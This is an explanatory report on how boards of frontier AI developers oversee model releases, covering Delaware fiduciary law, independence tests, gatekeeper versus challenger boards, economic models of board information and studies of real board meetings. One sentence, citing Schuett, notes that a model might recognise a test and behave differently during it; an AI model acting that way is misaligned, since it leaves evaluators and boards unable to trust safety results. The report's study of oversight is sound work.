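# Board independence and challenge in the oversight of AI developers

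## What a board decides and what makes a director independent

A board of directors holds legal authority over a company on behalf of its shareholders. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the company's risks, while the chief executive and other managers run the business from day to day. At a frontier AI developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, this oversight extends to decisions about whether to train, deploy, restrict, delay or withdraw a model that might do harm. Corporate governance reformers have long argued that boards oversee managers better when many directors are independent, with no job, financial interest or family tie that would sway their judgement. More recently, others have made a similar case for boards whose members differ in gender, ethnicity, age or nationality.

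### Powers, committees and duties

Many large US companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company's business is run "by or under the direction of" its board. In practice, managers run almost everything under the board's direction, because most directors are part-time. The directors themselves hire and remove the chief executive, set strategy, approve major transactions and review risk. The board acts by majority vote of the directors present at a meeting, so a single director cannot block a decision alone. A meeting normally needs more than half of all the directors.

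A board can also delegate its powers to a committee, which may have only one member. The committee can exercise the board's full authority, except over changes to the bylaws and matters that need a shareholder vote. A "safety committee" may therefore be able to block a release at one company but only offer advice at another.

Listed companies usually have board committees for audit, pay and nominations. The audit committee oversees the accounts, the auditors and internal controls. Banks often add a risk committee, which oversees the company's risks as a whole. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar arrangement for AI developers, drawing on practice in finance, aviation and nuclear power. Senior managers make the decisions that create or reduce risk, a chief risk officer advises and challenges them without making those decisions,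 and a board committee oversees the result.

Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's own account, names loyalty, which means putting the company's interests ahead of one's own, and care, which means making decisions on adequate information. Courts defer to the business judgement of directors who meet both duties. A director who studies the evidence and has no personal stake therefore has little to fear from a shareholder's lawsuit if a release they voted for later goes wrong. The main exception concerns boards that do not monitor the company at all. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell to proceed after a fatal listeria outbreak, because the complaint alleged that the board had made no effort to set up a system for monitoring food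 safety. A board with a working reporting system would normally meet this low standard.

Directors of an ordinary company may consider the public's interests only to the extent that doing so also benefits shareholders financially. A public benefit corporation is also for-profit, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. The law firm Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* describes the form as now common in industries from banking to artificial intelligence.

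The duty allows directors to balance interests more than it forces them to. Directors owe nothing directly to the people affected, who cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue or, in a listed company, those with at least $2 million worth if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, a 2% stake is worth $10 billion. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

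Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes the first court ruling, from July 2026, on the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors in a sale of control. The student lender MPower had accepted rescue financing that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%, at $2.25 a share, down from $15.50 in its last funding round. Shareholders sued the three independent directors who had approved it. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. He held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not seek the best price, and that the plaintiffs had challenged only the search for better financing and had not alleged that the directors were uninformed about the public benefit or about other affected people. The case did not concern product safety, but its reasoning suggests that the law would protect a board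 that gave up revenue to delay a dangerous model, and might protect a board almost as well if it weighed the same danger and released the model anyway.

### The formal tests of independence

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most companies that list shares on it to have a majority of independent directors. A director who fails any of several fixed tests on employment, pay and business dealings does not count as independent. To count any other director as independent, the board must decide that he or she has "no material relationship" with the company. Nasdaq's rules are similar. Neither exchange's rules apply to unlisted developers. A company that lists through an initial public offering has a year to reach the majority. The NYSE also exempts companies in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, so a founder with that much voting power can list a company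 without an independent majority.

The UK's rules grew out of two reviews. The Cadbury Report of 1992, as the legal blog Business Law Made Easy summarises it, promoted separate people as chair and chief executive, oversight by independent non-executive directors (directors with no management job) and rigorous internal control. A decade later, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, while the UK government asked Derek Higgs to review the role of non-executives. His report, published in January 2003, kept the British principle of "comply or explain", which lets a company depart from the code if it gives its reasons, but called for stricter criteria for independence and less room for discretion. The current edition of the code is the *UK Corporate Governance Code* (2024), issued by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator for audit and corporate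 reporting. It applies to financial years from January 2025, and its Provision 10 contains the test for independence.

| | NYSE | UK Code |
|---|---|---|
| Independent share of the board | A majority | At least half, leaving out the chair |
| Past employment | Within three years | Within five years |
| Pay beyond director's fees | More than $120,000 in any twelve months of the last three years | Any extra pay, including share options and performance pay |
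| Business dealings | Director's current employer trades with the company for more than $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater | A material business relationship within three years |
| Family | Close relative was an executive officer within three years | Close family ties to advisers, directors or senior employees |
| Large shareholding | No bar by itself | A warning sign if the director represents a significant shareholder |
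| Long service | No limit | A warning sign after nine years |
| Effect of crossing a line | Director cannot count as independent | Board may still call the director independent if it explains why |

British tests of a director's independence are less firm than American ones but cover more circumstances, particularly long service and links to big investors. In both countries, the board makes the final judgement on whether its own members are independent.

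### What the tests can miss

Friendship is the most obvious gap in the NYSE's fixed tests. A director who shared a flat with the chief executive at university, and has gone on holiday with her every year since, could still pass them all. The board could find the friendship "material", but the exchange's examples of material relationships are commercial, professional, charitable and familial, and the people applying the standard are the director's own colleagues. If they find the director independent under exchange rules and shareholders later challenge a deal in which an insider has an interest, Delaware judges presume that the director is disinterested unless the plaintiffs can produce "substantial and particularized facts" to the contrary. The NYSE's tests also set no limit on gifts to a charity that the director runs. The company need only disclose gifts above a threshold of $1 million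 or 2% of the charity's revenue.

Money can also bias a director who has no tie to managers. The NYSE does not treat even a large shareholding as a bar, since its concern is independence from management, and Delaware law likewise does not treat stock in a public benefit corporation as a conflict by itself. For most purposes this is sensible, because a director with shares has a reason to stop managers from wasting money. A safety decision is different, since a delay may protect the public at the expense of every shareholder, the director included. Consider an investor who holds stock in an AI developer, in the company that makes its chips and in a dozen start-ups that build on its models. That investor can pass the NYSE test and still lose a great deal from a postponed release. (An investor in a rival developer might have the opposite bias.)

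Every outside director, however scrupulous, depends on managers for information. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, observes that part-time directors rely on what executives report, and that executives may report what they think the board wants to hear. Campos and colleagues note that employees at each level have reasons to pass good news upwards, so even senior managers may see only a small part of the evidence about risk. Delaware law does little to make directors look further, because it protects those who rely in good faith on officers' reports. Schuett proposes an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, so that its head can tell directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of a risk. The UK has taken a similar approach. Under Provision 29 of the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024*, in force for financial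 years from January 2026, boards are expected to declare whether their most important internal controls are effective. However independence is defined, it excludes most of the people who understand a model best, because they work for the company that built it.

Finally, a director may owe the seat to someone with a stake in the decision. The holders of a majority of a Delaware company's shares can usually remove a director at any time without giving a reason. The NYSE tries to limit managers' influence by requiring a nominating committee made up entirely of independent directors. However, that requirement does not apply to companies with a controlling shareholder, and investors with a contractual right to name directors can bypass the committee. Delaware law also does not treat a nomination by an interested party as evidence, by itself, that the director is not disinterested. A director who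 passes every test may therefore know that one person can end the appointment. OpenAI has tried to reduce this dependence by giving a nonprofit power over board seats, and Anthropic has tried to do so by giving such power to a trust. This design changes whom the directors depend on, and its value depends on how the nonprofit or trust uses its power.

### Why AI safety decisions are hard to oversee

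Corporate law mostly assumes that the people harmed by a bad decision are the shareholders, who can sue or replace the directors. If a criminal group uses a model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on patients who own no shares and have no vote. Other dangerous industries deal with this through outside standards. The US aviation regulator, as Campos and colleagues point out, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failure at less than one per billion flight hours, and a manufacturer's board cannot choose a different limit. When Campos and colleagues wrote, AI developers had no comparable limit and set the acceptable level of risk implicitly through the safeguards they chose. A board that approves those safeguards is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much risk people outside the company should bear.

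The evidence is also hard for an outsider to judge. An audit committee can compare accounts with established standards and with last year's figures. Schuett lists the reasons why AI risk is harder to assess: many of the possible harms have no precedent, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, nobody can test for all of them, and a model might recognise a test and behave differently during it. The people who run the tests often built the model too. A director with a career in finance or law may not know which results to question.

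Boards usually meet on a schedule, but a test result can change the assessment of a model's risks a few days before launch. Some decisions are also irreversible. A developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, after publishing them. Delaware law lets directors meet by telephone, or act without a meeting if they all consent in writing, so a board can act quickly. It is less clear whether it can do so and still understand the issue. Campos and colleagues recommend a fixed procedure for escalating sudden changes in risk, and doing most of the analysis before the final training run, while there is still time to debate it.

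Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards fall short of what a model's abilities require. Schuett argues that because a pause would cost so much, the staff involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. This is the best argument for including someone without those incentives in the decision, but it is also a reason to doubt that the papers given to that person will be neutral.

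### What reaches the board in a release decision

Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in two weeks. A year ago, its board approved a safety policy that requires the company to reach a specified level of security if a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The rule, a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, is meant to keep the chance of about $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The new model scores 64%.

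Managers have already made many choices by this point, including how many attempts the model got at each task, which tools it could use and how many days the outside testers had. The security team now reports that security meets the required level except for two controls, which the team can finish in six weeks. The executive responsible for the risk proposes to launch on time with extra monitoring. The chief risk officer objects that the outside testers had only four days. The senior managers discuss it and vote to go ahead.

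The board receives a three-page paper containing the score, a description of the two missing controls, an explanation of the extra monitoring and a request to approve an exception to the policy. The paper omits the four days of testing and the chief risk officer's objection. If the security team had described its work as "substantially compliant", there might have been no exception to approve, and the directors might have learned of the launch from the news. The board's formal power over the release is the same in either case, but its actual influence depends on how managers describe the problem.

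A gatekeeper board would compare the paper with the policy and approve it, refuse it or send it back. A challenger board would ask who chose the length of the tests, what a release to a few hundred trusted customers would cost, and whether anyone had disagreed. Ideally, it would ask before the managers had settled on a date. A board of independent directors could act in either way, or it could read the three pages and approve them without question.

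So the case for independence in AI oversight depends on two separate questions. The first is whether directors without ties to management ask harder questions, and get answers, more often than directors with such ties. The second is whether that scrutiny leads to safer decisions, or whether managers who face it mainly learn to write better board papers. A company's independent directors could question management closely and the company could still release the model on the same day with the same two controls missing.

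## Gatekeeper boards and challenger boards in theory

Gatekeeper boards and challenger boards differ mainly in when they act, and most of their other differences follow from that timing. A challenger board that acts three months before a launch can still ask for longer outside testing, a smaller first release or a different security plan, while a gatekeeper board that acts two weeks before the launch can only rule on the plan that managers have prepared.

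A gatekeeper board judges a finished proposal against set criteria, relying mainly on the file that managers prepare. It needs a veto and a rule that obliges managers to bring the proposal to the board. Many AI developers have published no such rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most of the companies' published safety policies describe no board involvement. Where such a rule exists, part-time directors can review a proposal in an afternoon, managers know what standard they must meet, and an outsider can check later whether the board kept to its criteria. But the board can become a rubber stamp. If managers leave out a bad result, their file looks just like the file for a safe model, so the board may approve one release after another without learning that anything is wrong.

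A challenger board questions managers' assumptions, asks for alternatives and seeks its own information before a proposal is final. Its directors might talk to the engineers who ran a test, or hire outside testers to repeat it. They need time, access to staff and documents, and enough standing that managers answer them properly. They can do much of this without a veto, although managers can then ignore what they say. A challenger board can fail by losing managers' trust, so that they stop mentioning half-formed worries, or by raising so many questions that the company cannot decide anything. Directors who have spent three months helping to shape a release plan may also find it hard to reject the result.

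The distinction summarises two strands of writing about boards and belongs to no single author. *How Can Boards Find Their “Inner Challenger”?*, a short 2017 article by Stuart Jackson for the consultancy L.E.K., uses both labels. Jackson warns that a board whose members think like the chief executive will be a gatekeeper board, but he does not define the term. His example of a board that failed to challenge is Blockbuster's, which supported managers as they ignored a study from the early 1990s predicting that video-on-demand would begin to hurt rentals around 2000. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in 2010. Jackson wants directors to push a company to change faster, whereas a director worried about an AI model will often want the company to slow down, but both directors have to tell a successful chief executive something unwelcome.

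*The Impact of the Board on Strategy* (Stiles, 2001), a study of British companies, lists gatekeeping among the ways boards set limits on strategy. *The Role of the Board in Firm Strategy* separates strategic control from financial control, and argues that a board's preference between them depends partly on its power and on the information gap between managers and directors. Carroll, Ingley and Inkson treat control and strategy-making as conflicting roles that directors must reconcile. British writers on governance tend to want both at once. Morais, Kakabadse and Kakabadse, for example, describe chairs who aim for a board that is "both challenging and supportive" of executives.

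One board can challenge a plan in March and judge it against fixed criteria in June, but this may be rare. *How the Best Boards Engage with Management* (Rowley and Capron, 2025) reports that most boards keep to a single mode of engagement at all times. The business school IMD describes problems at each extreme, with some boards acting as a "rubber stamp" and others "embattled with the executive team" after trying to take part in strategy.

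### The agency argument for independent monitors

The usual case for independent directors comes from agency theory, which studies what happens when one person (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal). Shareholders are the principals and managers are their agents. Managers may prefer a larger company to a more profitable one, or may hide mistakes to keep their jobs. A shareholder with 0.01% of the shares has little reason to spend weeks checking on managers, since 99.99% of any benefit would go to other people. Shareholders therefore need someone to do the checking for them.

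In their 1983 paper *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen divided a decision into four steps: proposing an action, approving it, carrying it out, and measuring and rewarding performance. They called proposing and carrying out "decision management", and approving and measuring "decision control". They argued that a company should give these two jobs to different people when those who decide do not bear most of the financial consequences. Managers propose and carry out actions, while the board approves and monitors them.

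Directors are also spending other people's money, so they too need a reason to do the job well. Fama and Jensen argued that directors have one in their reputations. Many outside directors hold senior posts elsewhere and want other companies to see them as good judges of managers' decisions. A director who colludes with a chief executive puts that reputation at risk.

The reputation argument is weaker for safety decisions than for financial ones. If a director lets through a disastrous acquisition, the share price soon falls. If a director insists on a six-week delay that prevents a cyberattack, people see only the delay. Companies looking for new directors might well regard that director as difficult, and the people the delay protects do not choose directors.

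Fama and Jensen's scheme also fits a gatekeeper board better than a challenger board, because a gatekeeper's main task is to approve proposals. A challenger board gets involved while managers are still working out what to propose, which the scheme treats as managers' work. Directors help managers as well as check them, and the two roles interfere with each other. Fama and Jensen did recognise the helping role, writing that directors provide "an important support function" on specialised problems (quoted in Ferreira and Li, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*).

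### Why a chief executive may tell an independent board less

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a mathematical model of the interference between a board's two jobs, advising the chief executive and monitoring him. In the model, the board needs information from the chief executive to do either job well, and he chooses how much to share.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer has seen an ambiguous test result. If he tells the board, a director who used to run security at a bank may suggest a good solution. But the directors will then also know what to look into, so they will monitor him more closely and may make the decision themselves. He risks little by telling a board of his friends, who would probably leave the decision with him, but an independent board is more likely to overrule him. If the board is independent enough, the expected loss of control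 outweighs the value of the advice, and he keeps the result to himself, so directors who would be willing to intervene don't learn that there is a reason to.

Shareholders who foresee this may do better with a board that is friendly to management. It will overrule the chief executive less often than they would like, but it will know more. Adams and Ferreira conclude only that such a board can be best for shareholders, not that it usually is. Adams (2009) later used a large survey of directors to examine whether the advisory role encourages chief executives to share information.

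Adams and Ferreira also compare companies that have one board with companies that have two, as in Germany, where a supervisory board oversees a separate management board. Their argument suggests that having two bodies could let a chief executive discuss the test result freely with advisers who have no power over him, as long as they did not pass it on to the people who do. The drawback for safety is that the people with the veto would know less than the advisers.

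The model's central assumption is that the chief executive decides what the board learns. That is often true of strategy, where the important information may be a hunch about a competitor or a conversation with a possible partner. It is less true of test results, which are stored on servers and which dozens of employees have seen. A board that receives those results automatically does not have to be friendly to the chief executive to get them. It would still depend on managers for much else, including choosing which tests to run and explaining what a strange result might mean.

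### When the chief executive can ask an AI instead

In a working paper revised in August 2026, Ferreira and Li add an AI adviser to the problem. Their model also includes pay and the possibility of dismissal, which Adams and Ferreira's model leaves out.

In Ferreira and Li's model, a chief executive puts effort into finding a deal and then tries to assess it, which is too hard for her half the time. She can check her own answer, so she knows when she has failed, but the board does not. She can then ask the directors for help, and they solve the problem with probability *h*. But asking reveals that she failed, and a tough board will replace her because a new chief executive is likely to be more able. Shareholders choose *p*, the probability that the board turns out to be tough, which Ferreira and Li use as their measure of independence.

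Let *w* be the bonus she receives if the deal succeeds, and *B* the value she places on keeping her job. Asking the board for help gives her an expected bonus of *hw* and an expected loss of *pB*. If she stays silent, she fails to earn the bonus but keeps the job. So she asks only if

*p* ≤ *hw* / *B*.

Ferreira and Li draw their charts for a case in which directors solve 60% of the problems brought to them and the job is worth 0.048 to the CEO, where a successful deal is worth 1. The best bonus is then 0.04, so the highest level of independence at which she still asks for help is 0.6 × 0.04 / 0.048, or 50%. Shareholders could make the board more independent and raise her bonus so that she keeps asking for help, but in this case the larger bonus would cost them more than the added independence would earn.

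If she can secretly consult an AI system that solves a fifth of the problems that defeat her, the board's help raises her chance of solving one only from 20% to 60%. With the same bonus, she will then ask for help only if *p* is at most 33%. A friendlier board also makes looking for deals less risky for her, because she is less likely to lose her job if she finds one she cannot handle. Shareholders can therefore persuade her to look with a smaller bonus, of about 0.033. But the smaller bonus makes the board's help less valuable to her, so *p* has to fall again, to about 28%, before she will ask.

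In this example, a fairly mediocre AI adviser nearly halves the board's independence. Ferreira and Li assume that directors still give better advice than the AI, so the chief executive keeps consulting them and never relies on the AI. The board becomes less independent because she could consult the AI instead. This also makes the company less valuable, since shareholders keep weak chief executives for longer, and leaves her no better off, since her lower pay cancels out the greater security.

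AI can also improve the chief executive's own judgement. If it lets her solve problems 50% harder than before, on top of the changes above, *p* falls to about 23%. The board monitors her less, but here the company gains overall from the improvement because she makes better decisions for less pay.

If AI makes directors better advisers, the chief executive has more reason to consult them, and shareholders can choose a more independent board. But independence still falls if AI improves the chief executive's private alternative to the directors' advice by the same amount. For independence to rise, AI would have to improve the directors' advice by enough more than it improves the alternative.

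Ferreira and Li also consider a board that uses AI to find things out for itself, as a challenger board tries to do. They find that this has no effect on the chief executive's willingness to share information, because shareholders in the model have already chosen pay and board independence so that she tells the board everything. A board that already knows everything gains nothing by investigating, but a real board has a great deal to gain if managers withhold information from it.

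Ferreira and Li also note an exception that matters for AI developers. Honesty would be easier to secure if the board could prove that the chief executive had withheld information and her contract penalised her for it. They exclude this possibility because nobody can describe a future strategic problem in a contract. A dangerous test result is much easier to describe. A company could require managers to send the board every result above a given score within two days, and an auditor could compare the board's papers with the test logs.

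The case for a friendly board also depends on the stakes. In the example without AI, replacing a weak chief executive is worth about 1.4 times as much to shareholders as the job is worth to her. If that ratio rose above about 2.7, shareholders would choose a fully independent board and double her bonus so that she kept sharing information with it. Preventing a catastrophe could easily be worth more than this threshold. But the model includes only the benefit to shareholders, so a company might still choose a friendly board if most of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people.

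There are good reasons to be cautious about applying this theory directly. Ferreira and Li do not test it on data about real boards. They treat the board as a single person, so directors never disagree, and they assume that directors can solve any problem if they have the time. Directors of an AI developer may be much less able than managers to judge a dangerous model. If so, managers have little to gain from the directors' advice, and a friendlier board would not persuade them to share much. In the theory, a chief executive whose AI gives better advice than her board stops asking the board for advice.

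### Effective challenge in bank supervision

The friendly-boards argument concerns whether directors hear about a problem. Bank supervisors have addressed whether the people who hear about a problem can get anything changed. In April 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the models banks use to estimate things like the chance that a borrower will default. A bank that relies on a faulty model can lose a lot of money before anyone notices, and the people who built the model are poorly placed to find the fault. The regulators therefore asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can bring about changes.

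The guidance set three conditions for this. The challengers need incentives to find problems, which are stronger when they did not build the model and their pay does not depend on its approval. They need competence, meaning the technical skill to understand what the model does and where it might fail. They also need influence, which comes from formal authority, standing within the bank and support from senior people, so that somebody acts on what they find.

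Strength in one condition does not make up for the absence of another. For example, three people might examine the release of a new AI model. A retired ambassador on the board owns no shares and has no friends among the managers, but cannot tell a thorough test from a superficial one. The company's chief scientist can tell immediately, but holds $200 million of its stock. An outside academic has the skill and no financial interest, but can only send a letter. None of them could provide effective challenge alone. The stock exchange's independence rules would exclude only the chief scientist, because they cover part of the condition about incentives and neither of the other two.

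SR 11-7 was written for specialist staff inside banks, so applying it to company boards is an analogy. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that agency's earlier guidance the same day. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* states that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), regulators may still criticise a bank if its poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

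The idea of independent challenge seems to have survived. A summary of the FDIC's notice, *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), lists "effective independent challenge" among the new framework's emphases. But the guidance explicitly excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, by the consultancy Patomak. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about both. For now, the guidance gives even large banks no standard for challenging the frontier AI models they use, and it never applied to the developers that built those models.

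### An example with 100 releases

A hypothetical example shows how the benefits of challenge can disappear. Suppose that managers at an AI developer propose 100 releases over several years, and that 10 of them are unsafe. The managers' files contain clear evidence that 4 of the 10 are dangerous. A gatekeeper board reads the files and stops those 4, but the other 6 go ahead.

A challenger board reads the same files and also questions the managers. It finds the danger in half of the remaining 6 unsafe proposals by questioning them, so it stops 4 + 3 = 7. After having seven releases stopped, the managers start to write their files more carefully, and only 2 of the 10 unsafe proposals now come with clear evidence of danger. The managers also prepare better for questions, so the board finds the danger in only a quarter of the remaining 8. It now stops 2 + 2 = 4, the same number as the gatekeeper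 board did.

| Board | Unsafe releases evident from the files | Share of the rest found by questioning | Unsafe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | 4 of 10 | None | 4 |
| Challenger, managers open | 4 of 10 | Half | 7 |
| Challenger, files thinner | 2 of 10 | Half | 6 |
| Challenger, files thinner and answers guarded | 2 of 10 | A quarter | 4 |
| Challenger, files empty but questions still work | 0 of 10 | Half | 5 |

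The thinner files do little damage by themselves. If questioning still finds half of what the files omit, the challenger board stops 6 unsafe releases, and it would stop 5 even if the files contained no evidence of danger. Most of the loss comes from the board's questions becoming less productive. In practice, thinner files and less productive questions are likely to go together, because good questions usually start from something in the file. A director who reads that outside testers had four days can ask why they did not have ten, but may not think to ask if the file omits the length of the test.

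This is a reason to give a challenger board sources of information that managers do not control, such as outside testers who report to directors, or the internal audit team that Schuett recommends. These sources help the board most when managers share the least. They may also annoy managers and make them more guarded, but the board would depend less on managers' cooperation.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the challenger board, because it assumes that managers are equally open with a gatekeeper board however many releases it stops. A manager who wants to launch has a reason to leave evidence of danger out of the file for any board with a veto. If the gatekeeper board's files also showed danger in only 2 cases, it would stop 2 releases, half as many as the challenger board's 4.

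If a challenger board's questions delay one in ten of the 90 safe releases by a month, the company suffers nine needless delays in exchange for stopping at most three additional unsafe releases. That is worthwhile if an unsafe release could help someone attack a hospital, but not if it would merely give users some bad advice. Managers who resent the delays may also start describing new models as minor updates that do not need the board's attention.

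Finally, the table assumes that the board can stop any release it knows to be unsafe. Suppose instead that the challenger board can only advise, and that managers follow its advice half the time. Even with open managers, the 7 dangers it identifies would lead to an average of 3.5 cancelled releases, fewer than the 4 a gatekeeper board with a veto could stop without asking any questions.

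## What interviews, surveys and meeting records show about challenge

Boards meet in private, so researchers who want to know how often directors challenge managers have to ask the directors, read the minutes or get a company's permission to observe meetings. Interviews are fairly reassuring about directors' influence. Minutes and films of real meetings are less so, although directors may exert much of their influence before a meeting starts.

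### How directors describe their job

Stiles studied British companies by examining the views of 51 directors in depth, surveying 121 company secretaries (the officials who organise a board's business and keep its records) and interviewing several board members at each of four companies. He found little evidence that managers dominated their boards. *Boards strategizing in liminal spaces* (Concannon and Nordberg, 2017) reviews this work and reports that the boards he studied only occasionally rubber-stamped managers' plans. It also summarises McNulty and Pettigrew's 1999 research, which found that part-time directors of UK companies shaped strategic decisions, and how companies arrived at them, as well as formally approving them. In earlier work, the two researchers found that non-executives relied mainly on persuasion and building coalitions, while chairs were more assertive.

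Much of this evidence comes from directors describing their own influence, and directors who spend several days a month on a board have a reason to think their work there matters. Stiles's survey of company secretaries helps a little, because secretaries watch the board at work and have less of their own reputation at stake.

American directors describe a more cooperative role. Boivie, Withers and colleagues (2021), in *Corporate directors' implicit theories of the roles and duties of boards*, interviewed 50 directors and executives, all but two of whom had served on a listed company's board. A large majority of the directors thought they served shareholders best by helping managers, while a minority wanted to keep managers at arm's length to protect shareholders. Almost all agreed that they should act as the executives' strategic partners. They said that boards hardly ever try to vote down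 a proposal and prefer to improve it with questions and advice.

One director said that a board should not tell a chief executive his strategy is wrong, because the company pays him to make the decisions, but should replace him if he keeps making bad ones. This makes sense for ordinary strategy, where a company can usually survive a few mistakes and learn from them. It works less well for the release of a dangerous AI model, because the first bad decision may do the damage before the board has a record to judge him by.

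The directors also doubted that they could catch a dishonest manager. "You can't stop people from doing bad deals," one said, and a chief executive said he would need only one accomplice to steal $50 million from his company. Researchers have mostly assumed that directors can catch dishonesty. Boivie and colleagues cite an earlier review of 226 studies of boards, 200 of which relied mainly on agency theory, which treats directors as monitors.

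A board that works as a partner to executives can still challenge them. One executive described taking a rough version of a new strategy to directors individually, revising it after their comments, and then presenting a fuller version to the whole board, which questioned its assumptions. This is close to how a challenger board works, but the executive invited the directors to get involved and chose what to show them. Adams and Ferreira's theory predicts that an executive would be this open with directors who are unlikely to overrule him. We can't tell from the interviews what he would have shown a tougher board.

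These directors may also agree partly because of how they were found. The researchers recruited through the executive education centres of two universities, by email, and by asking each director to suggest others, and people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do.

Interviews with 25 chairs and 35 chief executives in New Zealand gave a different picture. The phrase they used most when discussing governance was "checks and balances", and they talked more about control than strategy. Some compared directors' questioning to a stress test, with managers as the crash test dummies. New Zealand's governance rules may explain part of the difference. The choice of interviewees may also explain part of it, because more than half were chief executives, who have to answer directors' questions.

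### Disagreement in board minutes

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What do Boards Really Do?*, a working paper from 2011, relied on minutes instead of directors' memories. Their sample consisted of companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. A digest of the paper, NBER's *What Do Boards Really Do?*, reports that the minutes covered a year at each company between 2007 and 2009, with 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings in total. (The digest counts nine companies, while Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach themselves count eleven.)

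The boards spent most of their time supervising managers, which accounted for 67% of the issues they discussed. They disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time. They asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues and took some initiative on 8.1%. On 99% of issues, the boards had only one option to consider.

These boards look more active if one counts meetings instead of issues. In 63% of meetings, the board made a request, took an initiative or failed to vote with the chief executive at least once. This figure is higher because a meeting covers several issues. If each meeting covered six issues, and each issue had a one-in-six chance of leading to one of these actions, about two-thirds of meetings would include at least one.

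A disagreement rate of 3.3% could mean that directors approve proposals with little scrutiny. It could also mean that managers drop proposals they expect the board to refuse, or that they settle objections beforehand, as the American executive did with his strategy. Concannon and Nordberg found signs of this in interviews with 20 directors in the Channel Islands. As codes and regulations made board meetings more formal, directors looked for informal settings outside the boardroom to discuss strategy. The minutes might therefore show little disagreement even if directors challenge managers hard between meetings, such as by telephone.

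Minutes are also edited. Somebody writes them up after the meeting, often aware that a court or regulator may read them, and the directors then approve the text. "The board discussed the proposal and approved it" could describe an hour of argument or two minutes in which nobody commented.

The figure for options is perhaps more worrying. Managers may well have considered several alternatives, but a director they did not consult in advance would see only the one they preferred. At an AI developer, the preferred option might be a full public release, which the board would never compare with a smaller one unless a director asked.

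### Six kinds of question on NHS boards

In 2008 and 2009, researchers sat in on three consecutive board meetings at each of eight National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England, for a total of more than 80 hours. Four of the organisations provided hospital care, and the other four mainly paid for local people's care. The researchers sorted the non-executive directors' questions and comments into six kinds, based on the response each seemed meant to get.

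| Kind | What the director wanted | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Managers to carry on as they were | Praise for a report on work with partners | 23 |
| Lesson-seeking | Practical lessons from past events | How the hospital had reduced sickness absence | 11 |
| Diagnostic | The cause of a problem or success | Why almost half of patients were waiting more than 31 days | 50 |
| Option assessment | A judgement on the merits of a course of action | The extra cost of screening every patient for an infection before surgery | 73 |
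| Strategy-seeking | A plan for reaching a goal | How managers would know whether improvements had lasted | 62 |
| Request for a fuller report | More or better information | A separate report on orthopaedics each time | 47 |

The directors made 266 interventions, or about one every 18 minutes. Only 9% were supportive. Half concerned options or strategy, but "option assessment" did not always mean comparing alternatives. Several of the examples only test the plan that managers had brought, so a board could ask many such questions and still see only one option.

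The exchanges were polite. The observers never saw an executive openly resist a non-executive's question or request, or the non-executives simply overrule the executives. Typically, an executive agreed to amend the minutes, chase up a promised action or bring the matter back to a later meeting. Counting questions cannot show whether these exchanges improved patients' care. It also captures tone poorly, since a friendly question about how clinics are coping with extra patients may be a veiled warning.

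How much directors contributed had no obvious relationship to their occupational background or length of service. Directors with an extra role, such as chairing the audit committee, were more active on related subjects. The agenda usually limited what directors asked about, which gives some power to whoever writes it. At one healthcare organisation in the sample, though, non-executives regularly visited wards and other clinical areas and had a fixed slot at board meetings to report what they had seen, so they could raise problems that were not in the managers' papers.

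The team saw both the public and private parts of meetings at only five of the eight organisations. Two others refused access to the private part, and one had not decided by the time the research ended. Directors may well question managers differently when the public is listening, and the most sensitive arguments probably took place in private.

### Doubts that directors keep to themselves

Observers of board meetings cannot record doubts that directors keep to themselves. In 2005, James Westphal and Michael Bednar published a survey of outside directors at more than 200 midsized listed companies, which the Stanford Social Innovation Review has summarised. They concluded that boards persist with failing strategies partly because of "pluralistic ignorance", in which a group goes along with something that hardly any of its members privately support because each assumes that the others support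 it. Directors with doubts keep quiet because they think they are alone, and their silence leads other doubters to think the same.

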